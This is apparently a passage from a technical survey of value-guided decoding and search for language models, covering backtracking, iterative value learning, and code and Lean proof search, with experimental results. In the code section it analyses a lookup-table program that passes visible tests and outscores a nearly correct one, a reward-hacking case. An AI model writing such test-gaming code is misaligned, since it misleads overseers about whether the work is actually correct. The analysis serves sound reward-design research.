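From any prefix, VGB chooses among the adjoining links in proportion to these weights. Such a random walk spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of the links that meet there. A complete answer y has only one link, and if VGB uses the checker's result r(y) as the value of y, that link has weight π₀(y) · r(y). The walk therefore visits right answers in proportion to their reference probabilities and never visits wrong ones, so its complete answers have exactly the same distribution as the filtered model's. Overrating a prefix makes the walk enter and leave it more often but doesn't change the proportions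 among complete answers.

### What the guarantee requires and costs

Errors in the values can still slow the walk. The main theorem assumes that the checker is available for complete answers and that every other estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. The number of steps then grows as H² · (1 + ε)⁴, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The walk may end at an incomplete answer, so the program may have to repeat it about H times, for a total on the order of H³. Making the walk spend more time at complete answers reduces the total to the order of H².

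The number of steps grows quadratically even when the values are exact. The weights of all continuations then add up to the value of the current prefix, so the walk backtracks as often as it moves forward. For 10,000 token decisions, H² is 100 million steps, far too many for ordinary use. For four blocks it is 16, although each step then requires generating candidate blocks.

A second theorem does not use the checker and requires the estimates to be accurate only on average over prefixes drawn from the target distribution. Its weaker guarantee is that most answers that are likely under the target keep at least a certain fraction of their target probability. That fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/H, and the bound on the number of steps grows as H⁵.

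### Brackets and Python tests

The experiments stop the walk at the first complete answer it reaches, which saves time but means the exact guarantee no longer holds. In one experiment, a small language model completes sequences of round and square brackets so that every bracket closes correctly. Rohatgi and colleagues chose an opening of a kind rare in its training data, which the model completed correctly only 2.8% of the time. They trained a value model on 10,000 completions and drew 3,000 answers with each method, without using the checker during generation.

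| Method | Average steps | Right answers | Distinct right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token reweighting | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 candidates for each 8-token block | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. Plain VGB combines high accuracy with the most variety, but a user who wants one right answer would do better to pick the best of eight candidates for each token. A user with a checker could repeat token reweighting until an answer passes, which would take about 29 steps on average (17/0.58), far fewer than one run of VGB.

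Using the value model more often improved accuracy here. With eight candidates per block, accuracy was 97.5% for blocks of one token, 72.6% for four and 20.6% for sixteen. Wang and colleagues found the opposite on AIME, where shortening the blocks below 4,096 tokens reduced accuracy. The completions here are only 17 tokens long, so errors have little room to accumulate and the benefit of more frequent selection outweighs the risk. However, raising the number of candidates per token from 8 to 32 lowered accuracy to 92.6%, presumably because it favoured tokens that the value model scored too highly.

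A second bracket experiment used the checker and compared the distribution of opening-bracket positions in the right answers. Over 12 difficult openings, the average error in this distribution was 0.39 for token reweighting and 0.25 for VGB. Adding momentum to VGB lost most of this improvement. Sampling whole answers until one passes gives the exact distribution and took about 600 steps on average, compared with about 420 for VGB. VGB saves only a modest number of steps here because the sequences are short and the reference policy succeeds at least 1% of the time.

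In the Python experiment, a model with half a billion parameters writes a test case for a function that appends an item to a list. The checker tests only whether the answer is a valid test case in the required format. The methods could use the checker at the end of generation, so they differed only in which valid tests they produced. VGB's distribution of list lengths was closer to the target, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2 for token reweighting (standard errors of 8.0 and 6.6). The two methods produced about the same mix of data types and number of distinct tests. In another comparison, of accuracy, VGB beat token reweighting when the value model's input was an average over all the generated tokens, but not when the input came from the last token alone.

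### Relative error when success is rare

These guarantees concern relative errors, which are hardest to control on difficult problems with 0/1 rewards. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a model generates H random bits, and only one string is correct. Suppose H is 40 and a value model returns 0 for the first 20 bits and exact values afterwards. Its absolute error is never more than about one in a million, but it gives no guidance until the first 20 bits are all correct, which happens by chance about once in a million attempts. Measuring average squared error on the training data would not reveal this problem.

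If the absolute errors are small compared with the prompt's success probability, adding a small constant to every estimate satisfies the second theorem's assumption. The constant keeps a promising prefix from getting a value near 0. But choosing the constant requires a rough estimate of that probability, which is hard to get when the reference policy almost never succeeds.

The assumptions also fail when the value model gives a positive score to a prefix that can't lead to a right answer, because the true value is 0 and any positive estimate is too large by an infinite factor. This happens in the parity task, but VGB still found right answers faster than token reweighting once the value model had learned the easier check. Accuracy on the reference policy's own text isn't enough either, because steering leads to prefixes that are rare in that text.

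When no checker is available during generation, the value model also has to score the finished answer, so VGB can return a wrong answer that the value model rates highly.

### Backtracking in later work

Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, ask how to reach a right answer in the fewest steps when a procedure may resume from any earlier prefix. VGB is a special case of their framework. They prove that the best procedure never has to go back more than one step. It draws a continuation, keeps it if it lowers the expected number of remaining steps, and otherwise discards it and draws again. This can take exponentially fewer steps than independent attempts, as in the earlier example with 20 yes-or-no choices.

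The proof assumes exact knowledge of the expected remaining steps. Azarmehr and colleagues extend the result to estimates with independent random noise, but this assumption does not fit a value network well, because the network returns the same error every time it scores the same prefix. They also show that no efficient algorithm exists if an adversary can choose errors within a factor of 1 ± ε. This does not contradict the guarantee for VGB, because the two results concern estimates of different quantities. On the Game of 24, where the task is to make 24 from four numbers, their method solved 81% of the puzzles in the better of two runs. Tree-of-Thoughts, an earlier search method, solved 74% and used about a quarter more tokens.

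*Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested backtracking on standard mathematics benchmarks, which the VGB experiments did not include. Its methods keep every earlier prefix in a pool, so a low score does not eliminate a prefix permanently. Always extending the highest-scoring prefixes in the pool would not help, because an older prefix that was outscored once would still be outscored by the same prefixes. One method therefore ranks only a random part of the pool in each round, and the other resamples from the whole pool. Across benchmarks and model sizes, both methods were consistently more accurate than strong baselines guided by process reward models for the same number of generated tokens, and they matched the baselines' accuracy with a fraction of the tokens.

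These gains suggest that search procedures discard useful partial solutions in mathematics. However, the scores came from process reward models, which Tran and colleagues describe as poor estimates of the generator's success probability. Search guided by a value model trained on that generator's rollouts might discard fewer useful partial solutions, leaving less for backtracking to recover.

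## Repeated rounds of value learning

Backtracking lets a generation procedure recover from some of the value model's errors, but it doesn't fix the value model itself. Retraining the value model on steered answers can correct some of these errors, because it makes the training text more like the text the model has to score.

The mismatch can be large. On MATH, Q♯'s steered answers diverge from Llama 3.1 8B by 8.69 nats, so a typical steered answer is about 6,000 times as likely with guidance as without it. Suppose 0.1% of the reference policy's answers to a problem begin with an unpromising opening. A set of sixteen samples includes that opening only 1.6% of the time, so the value model usually has to extrapolate its value from other text. If the model rates the opening fifty times as highly as the alternatives, strong steering raises the opening's share to about 5%, and a set of sixteen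 steered samples includes it 54% of the time. The checker then marks most of those answers wrong, and retraining lowers the estimate.

Underestimates are harder to correct this way. If the value model gives a good opening a fiftieth of the value it gives the alternatives, steering makes that opening about fifty times rarer, and the new samples almost never include it. Keeping the first round's data reduces this problem, because those samples came from the unsteered policy, which produces the opening at its normal rate.

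### Iterative Value Refinement

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding*, first described the method that they now call Iterative Value Refinement. The version they published at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, keeps the algorithm and renames its parts. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes four answers to every training prompt. In the first round, this is the unmodified reference policy.
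2. A reward model scores each answer.
3. Every prefix of an answer gets that answer's score as its target, and the value model learns to predict the targets with a squared-error loss.
4. The new value model steers the policy, which then writes the answers for the next round.

The steering uses the older rule, exp(V/η), with η = 0.5 during data collection, and computes values only for the 20 most probable tokens. Generating steered text is slow, so Liu, Li and colleagues run the value model only at every second or fourth token. Running it at every token took 2.7 to 4.4 times as long as running it at every fourth token and did not increase the reward.

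They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, assistant dialogue and instruction following, using reference policies with three and eight billion parameters. All the experiments used learned reward models. The table gives the average reward when each value model guides a block search. The two tasks use different reward models, so their scores are not comparable.

| Value model | Summaries | Dialogue |
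|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Value Augmented Sampling | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Iterative Value Refinement, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Iterative Value Refinement, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The second round added 0.05 to the score on summaries and 0.3 on dialogue. A third round raised the dialogue score only to 3.15, and drawing five answers per prompt was little better than drawing four. In a separate comparison on dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the guided replies to the reference policy's in 77.52% of cases. The win rate was 68.49% for Value Augmented Sampling and 72.45% for direct preference optimisation, which trains the model's own weights on pairs of answers. Liu, Li and colleagues give no win rate for a single round, so it is unclear how much the repeated rounds contributed to the 77.52%.

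The comparison with the older methods also involves unequal amounts of data. By the paper's estimate, Iterative Value Refinement uses eight times as much training computation as Value Augmented Sampling, consistent with its four samples and two rounds. No run used the second round's budget for more unsteered answers instead. But a fifth unsteered answer helped so little that adding more would probably not have produced the whole 0.3 gain on dialogue.

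The paper argues informally that a value model becomes more accurate where it matters if its training data cover the text that the best policy would write, and that steered text is closer to this than unsteered text. The paper also acknowledges that the method depends on the reference policy. Because steering chooses among the policy's most probable tokens, it cannot find good answers entirely outside what the policy typically writes. For a hard mathematics problem, those may be the only correct answers.

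None of these experiments covers mathematics or code, and none allows answers longer than 1,024 tokens. The experiment closest to having a yes-or-no outcome tests whether the guided model resists 200 harmful requests disguised with jailbreak techniques. As graded by LlamaGuard-2, a safety classifier, guidance raised the share of safe replies from 92.87% to as much as 97.48% for Llama 3 8B, and from 65.27% to as much as 86.17% for a version without safety training. Liu, Li and colleagues do not state which reward trained the value models, so the experiment is not evidence about 0/1 rewards. Even if LlamaGuard-2 also supplied the training labels, they would come from a learned classifier that makes mistakes.

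### Finishing each answer with the reference policy

Zhou and colleagues also collect steered text for Q♯, but only for the beginning of each answer. From the second round on, their algorithm works as follows:

1. The steered policy writes an answer up to a randomly chosen token.
2. The reference policy takes over and writes the rest.
3. The checker marks the result, and every prefix that ends in the reference policy's part gets the mark as its label.
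4. The program adds these examples to those from earlier rounds and trains a new value model from scratch on all of them.

The idea comes from DAgger, a method for teaching a system to imitate an expert. A learner trained only on the expert's behavior has no examples of what to do after a mistake the expert never made. DAgger therefore lets the learner act and has the expert label the situations it reaches with the action to take. In Q♯, the steered policy generates the situations, and rollouts of the reference policy supply the labels.

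In Q♯, the reference policy finishes each answer, which keeps the learning target fixed. After "Tom starts with 10", the reference policy succeeds 5% of the time, however good the steering has become, so labels from every round measure the same p and the value model can learn from all of them together. In Iterative Value Refinement, the steered policy both starts and finishes the answer. Its success rate changes from round to round, so older labels measure the success rate of an earlier policy. The labels also depend on the η used to collect them, while a Q♯ value model works for any η.

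One advantage of finishing rollouts with the steered policy is that the labels measure what will happen under guidance. The exact rule only mildly prefers a continuation with p = 0.9 to one with p = 0.5, because it assumes that later steering will be exact. If the value model is too inaccurate to steer exactly, a stronger preference would produce more correct answers, and labels from steered rollouts would show this.

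The second round raised validation accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K, with Llama 3 8B as the reference policy, and from 67.4% to 68.5% on MATH, with Llama 3.1 8B. These gains are about nine problems on GSM8K and eight on MATH. Zhou and colleagues saw no major improvement after two rounds. The second value model learns from both rounds' data, so some of its gain may come from having more data. A run with 32 unsteered samples per problem instead of 16 would test this, but the paper's ablations do not include one.

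Their convergence proof covers a slightly different algorithm, which adds one random token where the reference policy takes over. The practical version omits this token. Adding it ensures that the data include continuations the current value model underrates, but it also weakens the guarantee, because the bound grows with the number of possible tokens and with the average of (1 − p)/p after the random token. A random token often ruins a solution, which makes p very small.

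### What exact values leave for a second round

With exact values, a second round would be redundant. Treating the steered policy as the new reference policy and steering it again multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/η) twice, and

exp(r/η) · exp(r/η) = exp(r/(η/2))

So k rounds at η give the same distribution as one round at η/k. In the egg problem, one round at η = 0.5 raises the success probability from 0.56 to 0.90, and a second raises it to 0.986. Setting η to 0.25 in the first round has the same effect and needs no new data. If η is already well chosen, later rounds can help only by correcting errors in the values.

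This equivalence requires each round to add its steering to that of the previous rounds. Liu, Li and colleagues describe this step in two ways. In their algorithm listing, the steered policy replaces the reference policy, so the steering accumulates and the final procedure must run every round's value model. In the main text's equation, only the newest value model steers the original model. This takes less compute, but it can cause problems when rewards are 0 or 1.

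Suppose the first round steers the egg problem exactly at η = 0.1. The steered policy then succeeds 99.9995% of the time after "24" and 99.91% of the time after "10", because it nearly always corrects the mistake later. A value model that learns these success rates gives the two continuations nearly the same score. If this value model alone then steers the original model, the model chooses "10" about 40% of the time, as it does without steering, and has to correct the mistake later. Exact values would still produce that correction, but estimated values make it less certain, and it was easier to get the answer right at the early choice.

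### When all the labels agree

As this example suggests, 0/1 labels become less informative as the policy succeeds more often, and their variance approaches 0 as the success probability approaches 1. A few rollouts are enough to show that "24" is better than "10" when the reference policy finishes the answers, but when the steered policy finishes them, it takes about 4,700 rollouts from each prefix for the difference to reach two standard errors.

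Graded scores do not necessarily run out in this way. A reward model can still score one good summary above another, and the dialogue scores in Iterative Value Refinement kept rising slightly in the third round. Returns may therefore diminish for different reasons with the two kinds of reward, so we cannot infer how many rounds are useful for mathematics from the finding that two are enough for dialogue.

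Measured success rates are still far from this extreme. Q♯ raised Llama 3.1 8B to 46.7% on MATH, so many problems would still have mixed labels even if the steered policy finished the answers. The effect would appear sooner on GSM8K, where the same model reaches 85.1%.

The safety experiment may be an example. The value model that learned from the model without safety training worked better than the one that learned from the safety-trained model, even for guiding the safety-trained model. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a model without safety training gives more diverse answers. If the rewards were safe-or-unsafe labels, a simpler explanation would be that the labels varied more for that model. About 65% of its answers were safe, compared with 93% of the safety-trained model's, so the label variances would be 0.23 and 0.07 respectively.

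Q♯ finishes each response with the reference policy, which keeps the labels mixed at any given prefix. But steering tends to produce prefixes with a high p, where most labels are 1 again. Q♯'s filter then drops more of the problems that steering already solves, which does little harm.

Problems on which every rollout fails are more serious. A second round can build on the best failures if a reward model scores them, but a checker does not rank them. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, sixteen samples will include a success only 1.6% of the time. When they include none, the problem adds nothing to Q♯'s training data.

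Repeated rounds could still help with such a problem if the value model has learned something relevant from other problems. Suppose this knowledge leads the steered policy to prefixes from which the reference policy succeeds 1% of the time instead of 0.1%. Sixteen samples in the next round would then have a 15% chance of including a success, which would add the problem to the training data. If the success rate rose to 10%, that chance would be 81%. When p is exactly 0, or when other problems teach nothing relevant, further rounds only produce more failures. The published accuracies do not show whether Q♯'s second round added any problems that the first had to drop.

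### Retraining the policy as well

An alternative is to update the reference policy too. If training on solved problems makes the language model better at mathematics in general, it may solve some problems that it always failed before. This goes beyond guided decoding because the model is no longer frozen, but value models play the same role in collecting the data.

*ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy and the value model in repeated rounds. In each round, the two models together run a tree search, which explores several continuations of each partial solution and spends more effort on the promising ones. The method keeps the solutions with right answers, which it identifies by comparing text or by asking a language model to judge. It then fine-tunes the policy on these solutions and retrains the value model on the search tree.

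Their value target differs from the success probability p. In a correct solution with K steps, the target rises by 1/K at each step and reaches 1 at the end. If the egg problem takes two steps, "Tom starts with 24 eggs" gets 0.5, even though p there is 0.9. The target therefore measures progress as well as the chance of success. It favours shorter solutions and cannot simply replace p in the exact steering weight.

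Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues report that the method beat two earlier self-training methods in every round, on three language models. But a problem too hard for the search to solve still adds nothing to the training of either model, because value targets exist only for prefixes on or near a correct solution.

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran four such rounds on 747,000 mathematics problems. In each round they rebuilt both the policy and a process preference model, which scores the steps of a solution. Accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% for the original seven-billion-parameter model to 90.0%. They used tree search both to produce the step-by-step verified solutions for training and to answer questions with the finished system. The 31-point gain therefore combines the effects of a retrained policy, a retrained scorer and extensive search, so we cannot tell from it what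 repeated value learning would achieve with a frozen policy.

*ReST-RL* (2025) first trains the policy on programming tasks over several rounds, then freezes it and trains a value model for it. The value model therefore only has to fit one fixed policy, but it cannot help the policy find better solutions while the policy is being trained.

### A moving policy and a frozen value model

In *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrain the policy at every step and keep the value model fixed, the reverse of Iterative Value Refinement. Their method, APIVIS, builds on GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. GRPO makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and answers that score below it less likely. If the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, none scores above or below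 the average, so the group has no effect.

For every prompt, APIVIS generates six answers, three by ordinary sampling and three with search. The search works on chunks of reasoning, which usually end at a blank line:

1. At a chunk boundary, the policy proposes four candidates for the next chunk.
2. The value model scores the candidates and some of their possible continuations, eight evaluations in all. Part way through, the program drops the lower-scoring half of the candidates, so that the remaining evaluations go to the better ones.
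3. The program keeps the highest-scoring chunk sequence and continues the answer from there. It searches at most ten chunks per answer.
4. The checker marks all six finished answers, and GRPO compares them as one group.

Random noise in the candidates' scores keeps the selection from being fully deterministic. An additional loss makes a searched chunk more likely if its estimated value exceeds that of the prefix before it or of the policy's own candidate. This loss applies even if the final answer is wrong.

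Liu, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 100 steps. They then tested each policy without search or guidance on MATH-500, two years of AIME, and OlympiadBench. The smaller model's average accuracy was 27.79% with APIVIS and 25.26% with plain GRPO. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training method, 4B model | Average accuracy (%) | GPU-hours |
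|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 36.82 | 50.6 |
| GRPO with conventional tree search | 36.29 | 145.9 |
| GRPO with the APIVIS search | 39.32 | 153.5 |
| APIVIS, with the additional loss | 40.02 | 160.5 |
| APIVIS, searching only at uncertain points | 39.98 | 98.2 |

Most of the 3.2-point gain comes from the search. How the search uses the values seems to matter, since conventional tree search with the same budget did slightly worse than no search. During training, the 4B model's answers were right 35.1% of the time with search and 29.7% without it.

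These results are uncertain because each configuration was trained with only one seed, so we don't know how much the averages would vary between training runs. The two AIME sets also make up half of the average but have only 30 problems each. On AIME 2025, the 4.17-point gain over GRPO corresponds to little more than one problem. APIVIS also used more than three times as many GPU-hours as GRPO, and the comparison does not show what GRPO would have achieved with the same computation. The version that searches only at uncertain points uses about twice as many GPU-hours as GRPO and is nearly as accurate as the full version.

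The additional loss can train the policy on problems it always fails. At one late checkpoint of the 1.7B model, all six answers were wrong in 31 of 64 groups, so GRPO got no training signal from nearly half of the prompts. In those groups, about a quarter of the answers contained searched chunks that qualified for the additional loss, totaling 10,209 tokens. This single measurement does not show how often groups failed throughout training.

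In such a group, the checker provides no evidence that any chunk was useful. The training signal comes entirely from the value model, so the policy learns any errors in that model's estimates. The version that searches only at uncertain points excludes wrong answers from the additional loss and still reaches 39.98%. Although the two versions also search in different places, this result gives little reason to think that learning from failed answers contributed much.

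Liu, Wu and colleagues prove that choosing chunks by exact values cannot lower the expected success rate. If every estimate is within ε of the true value and the search covers at most K chunks, the loss is at most 2Kε. For ten chunks and an error of 0.05, this bound is 1, which does not rule out a success rate of 0. The theorem therefore gives little assurance for a real value model, whose errors on hard problems may well exceed 0.05.

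Wang and colleagues trained the frozen value model for Value-Guided Search, so even at the start it predicted a different model's chances of success. It could still be useful. On instruction following, Liu, Li and colleagues found that a value model trained on a 3B model's answers raised the rewards of a 1B and an 8B model about as much as those of the 3B model. But success in mathematics depends more on whether a particular model can finish a particular solution.

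Training then changes the policy further, which changes every p. A frozen value model can still guide the search after some of this change, because the search depends mainly on how the prefixes are ranked. The ranking would stay the same if training multiplied the odds of success from every prefix by the same factor, as exact steering does. But when the policy learns to finish some kinds of solution and not others, the ranking changes and the frozen value model becomes misleading.

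Liu, Wu and colleagues compared the value model's scores for candidates with actual outcomes on 35 validation problems near the end of training. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.239 for the 1.7B model (95% confidence interval 0.035 to 0.433) and 0.146 for the 4B model (−0.075 to 0.368). For the 4B model, the top-scored candidate was no better than average. The value model may rank the larger model's candidates less well, but the intervals overlap too much to establish this.

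The two correlations come from different models, each measured at a single checkpoint, so they are not evidence that the value model became outdated during training. Liu, Wu and colleagues propose monitoring such correlations to decide when to retrain the value model. This would require measuring them for the same policy at several points in training, starting before the first update.

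## Code and formal proofs: checkers that can run during generation

The decoding procedure can often run a program before committing to it, and a proof checker can test each step of a formal proof as soon as the model has written it. Each test result can then be used in place of a value model's prediction. For most mathematics problems, the checker is not available once a user enters a new question, so the procedure has to rely on the value model.

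### Visible and hidden tests

When hidden tests decide the reward, discarding programs that fail the visible tests works best if the model is already fairly good at the task. Suppose all correct programs pass the visible tests and 5% of incorrect programs do too. If 10% of the samples are correct, 69% of those that pass are correct. If only 1% of the samples are correct, 17% of those that pass are. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some program passes but doesn't change these proportions.

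A value model can help before this filter by increasing the share of generated programs that are correct. In the harder case, increasing that share from 1% to 10% would raise the share of correct programs among those that pass from 17% to 69%, provided that guidance doesn't also make wrong programs more likely to pass. A value model can also help after the filter by choosing among the programs that pass.

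Some methods run more tests instead. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) describes S\*, which samples programs in parallel, debugs them repeatedly, and chooses between candidates by running them on newly generated inputs. These inputs come without correct outputs, so the runs show where two programs differ but not which one is right.

### All tests passed, or a share of them

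The reward for a program can be 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, or it can be the share of tests passed. The share distinguishes a program that passes six of ten tests from one that passes none, so the value model can learn from problems that the reference policy never fully solves.

It can also score a lookup table above a program that is almost correct. Suppose the egg problem becomes a function with ten tests, nine of them visible. One program is a lookup table that returns the right answers for the nine visible inputs and 0 for anything else. Another multiplies and subtracts correctly but misspells a variable name in its last line, so it crashes every time. The lookup table scores 0.9 and the second program scores 0, although correcting one word would make the second program right for every input. The strict reward gives both 0.

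The same problem affects steering. Suppose the second program still lacks its last line, and 80% of rollouts write it correctly while the rest crash. The expected share of tests passed is then 0.8, against 0.9 for the lookup table. At η = 0.1, the older rule, exp(expected reward/η), favors the lookup table over the better program by a factor of 2.7. With the strict reward, p is 0.8 for the better program and 0 for the lookup table, so any value-based rule favors the better program.

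The exact rule would also choose correctly with the share as the reward. Its weights are

exp(0.9/0.1) ≈ 8,100 for the lookup table

0.8 · exp(1/0.1) + 0.2 ≈ 17,600 for the better program

But the second weight requires a value model that predicts the whole distribution of shares, like Zhou and colleagues', and not just the average.

### Judging half a program

A partial program is hard to score because it often cannot run. It may stop inside a loop or before the line that returns a result. Even an experienced programmer may not know what a variable is for until later lines use it. *RPM-MCTS* identifies the difficulty of evaluating intermediate steps as a main weakness of tree search for code. It evaluates those steps by retrieving material from a knowledge base instead of training a process reward model.

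The oldest way to score a partial program is to finish it and then test it. *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced planning-guided transformer decoding (PG-TD), which searches over tokens this way. The language model completes each partial program, and the share of visible tests the completed program passes becomes the value of the prefix. This measures a real outcome, but every estimate requires at least one completion, and a single completion gives a noisy estimate.

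CodeRL, by Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), trained a second network, called a critic, to predict whether a program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass every test. The critic is an early value model for code, although CodeRL used it mainly to train the policy and to find which parts of a program to keep or repair.

EG-CFG (Lavon, Katz and Wolf, 2025) executes code during generation. It samples several short continuations, runs them on the visible tests, and adds the execution traces to the prompt. The next tokens come from a mixture of the model's predictions with and without the traces. The method relies on the language model to interpret the traces and has no network that estimates p.

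Breaking a task into functions allows smaller pieces of a program to be tested. In *PaT* (2026), a generator first writes a whole program, and a planner divides the task into smaller ones only if that program is inadequate. When it does, the final program combines helper functions that have passed their own tests. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* also tests individual functions, but it uses the 0/1 results as training labels for the policy rather than as guidance during generation.

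Other checks don't require running the program. *Projectional Decoding* (2026) maintains a model of the unfinished program's structure and rules out tokens that would break a stated constraint. In its example, a total must never be negative, so the procedure rejects a token that would allow a negative value. Such a check can rule out invalid continuations, but it doesn't rank the rest by how likely they are to lead to a correct program.

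### Training and search in ReST-RL

*ReST-RL* is the most detailed test here of a value model for code. It first trains the policy with a variant of GRPO, in which partial programs serve as additional starting points:

1. The policy writes 30 programs for each problem, and the share of tests passed is the reward.
2. The procedure drops problems on which the rewards barely vary.
3. If the best program passes at least 90% of the tests, prefixes of that program become new prompts, with earlier prefixes more likely than later ones.
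4. GRPO trains the policy on the original problems and the new prompts, with fresh completions each time.

Starting partway through a good program raises the success rate on hard problems, so more groups contain answers with different rewards. But the 90% threshold also lets in flawed programs. The lookup table from the egg example would meet it exactly, and its opening lines would become prompts for further training.

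After two rounds of training, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.5%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary GRPO. Standard deviations across four independent runs were about one point, so the difference is unlikely to be noise.

A value model then learns from tree searches over the training problems, while the policy stays frozen. Each branch is one line of code. The policy completes programs from many points in the tree, and the tests are run to score them. The training target for each partial program is the average score of the completions below it. These averages probably overstate the policy's unguided performance somewhat, because the search returns more often to promising branches.

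At generation time, the procedure works as follows:

1. The search moves down the tree of partial programs, choosing lines with high estimated values but giving a bonus to lines it has rarely visited.
2. At a partial program that it has not yet extended, the policy writes five completions.
3. The first line of each completion becomes a new branch, which the value model scores. The complete programs go into a pool.
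4. After 20 rounds the pool contains about 100 programs, and the procedure returns the one to which the value model gives the highest score.

The procedure runs no tests during this search, so it treats code like a mathematics problem without an answer key. The experiments therefore don't show how much the value model would add to a search that already discards programs that fail the visible tests.

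### What the value model added

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B with 100 candidates per problem. Only the last row uses the policy from the first stage. APPS-500 is a set of 500 programming problems scored by the average share of tests passed. On BigCodeBench and the other benchmarks in the average, a program counts only if it passes every test.

| Method | APPS-500 | BigCodeBench | Average |
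|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no guidance | 11.8 | 41.8 | 50.3 |
| Best of 100, preference reward model | 16.5 | 44.1 | 53.1 |
| Best of 100, reward model trained on test results | 21.4 | 44.9 | 54.9 |
| Tree search, reward model trained on test results | 22.1 | 44.1 | 55.0 |
| Tree search, value model | 41.5 | 47.1 | 61.5 |
| Tree search, value model and trained policy | 64.2 | 50.6 | 68.9 |

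The preference reward model was trained on comparisons of answers, not on the results of running code. Choosing programs with it still beats generating just one, but replacing it with a reward model trained on test results adds 1.8 points to the average. This second model is good enough to choose among finished programs, but using it in a tree search adds only 0.1 points. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a scorer trained only on complete answers helped the search. The difference may be that unfinished code looks less like a complete answer than unfinished reasoning does.

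With the untrained policy, the value model raises the average by 11.2 points over a single program. About two-thirds of that gain comes from APPS-500, the only benchmark that gives credit for partial success. The gain on BigCodeBench is 5.3 points. A system trained to maximise the share of tests passed would probably gain most where that share is also the score, so the APPS-500 figures are a weaker measure of how often programs became fully correct.

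The share of tests passed can also provide little detail. In the searches used to collect training data, programs from the untrained Qwen3-8B had a mean reward of 0.37 but a median of 0.01. At least half of them therefore passed almost no tests, and the share could rarely distinguish between these failures. For the trained policy, the median was 0.78.

A further experiment separates the effect of tree search from that of scoring finished programs. With the trained policy and the same value model, tree search scored 64.2% on APPS-500, while choosing the best of 260 independent programs scored 61.9% in about the same time, 41.5 seconds per problem. One unguided program scored 56.5%. Scoring finished programs therefore accounted for 5.4 points of the 7.7-point improvement, and guiding their generation added the other 2.3. The comparison covers only one model and one benchmark.

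Search has a larger effect when the policy is weaker. With the untrained policy and 100 candidate programs, 20 rounds of five completions scored 41.5%, while five rounds of 20 scored 32.7%. The longer search could use the value model more often to decide where to continue, but it took 41.5 seconds instead of 28.6.

A value model trained for the original policy remained useful after the policy changed. It raised the trained policy's APPS-500 score from 56.5% to 63.0%, nearly as much as a new value model did. This is more encouraging than the low correlations that Liu, Wu and colleagues measured for their frozen value model in mathematics. The code-trained value model also raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH from 78.0% to 82.8%, but the baseline was a single answer, and majority voting over the same number of candidates might have done as well.

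*From Search to Policy* uses tree search on code problems only to generate training data, and reports single-attempt accuracy up to 4.4 points higher than GRPO's. The trained policy answers without search, which avoids the delay at generation time, but this approach cannot improve a frozen model served through an API.

### Checking every step of a proof

A formal proof in Lean is a program built from *tactics*, instructions that simplify a goal, apply a known theorem or split a goal into parts. After each tactic, Lean either reports an error or shows the goals that remain. If a tactic turns "P and Q" into the goals P and Q, the prover must prove both but can work on them separately. When no goals remain, the proof is complete.

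*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that the reward in theorem proving is typically 1 or 0 for a completed proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) considers a model that writes a whole proof before Lean checks it, and defines the ideal value of a prefix as the probability that it ends in a valid proof. This probability rises as the correct part grows and drops to 0 at the first error, because later tactics cannot repair the error.

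A prover that works step by step doesn't need a value model to find these errors, since Lean rejects the tactic immediately and the search tries another. But a valid step may not be useful. Kripner and Straka (2026) found in *NanoProof* that 18% of otherwise valid tactics in one representative run led back to a goal already on the path. Their prover detects such loops by comparing goals. A valid tactic can also lead to a new goal that is harder than the old one or impossible to prove, which a simple comparison can't detect.

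### How AlphaProof counts the steps left

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover. One network with three billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates the value of the current proof state. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so the shorter the remaining proof, the higher the state's best possible value.

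When Lean accepts a complete ten-tactic proof, it reports only that the proof is valid. Ordinary outcome labelling would give every state along that proof the same label, 1. AlphaProof uses a reward of −1 per tactic, so the states get training targets of −10, −9 and so on up to −1, which also show how many tactics remain.

If a proof splits into independent goals, the value is the negative of the number of steps in the longest branch. Two goals that need three and seven steps have a joint value of −7, while two that need five steps each have a value of −5. Both splits take ten steps in total, but Hubert and colleagues favor the balanced one to encourage the prover to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

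The search converts the estimated number of remaining steps T into a score between 0 and 1:

Q = γ^(T−1)

γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, three remaining steps give 0.81 and eight give 0.48. Q would be the chance of completing all later steps if each had the same independent chance γ of succeeding, but real steps differ in difficulty. A three-step proof whose tactics each have a 10% chance of being sampled gets a higher score than an eight-step proof whose tactics each have a 90% chance, even though the first has a 0.1% chance of appearing in one rollout and the second has a 43% chance.

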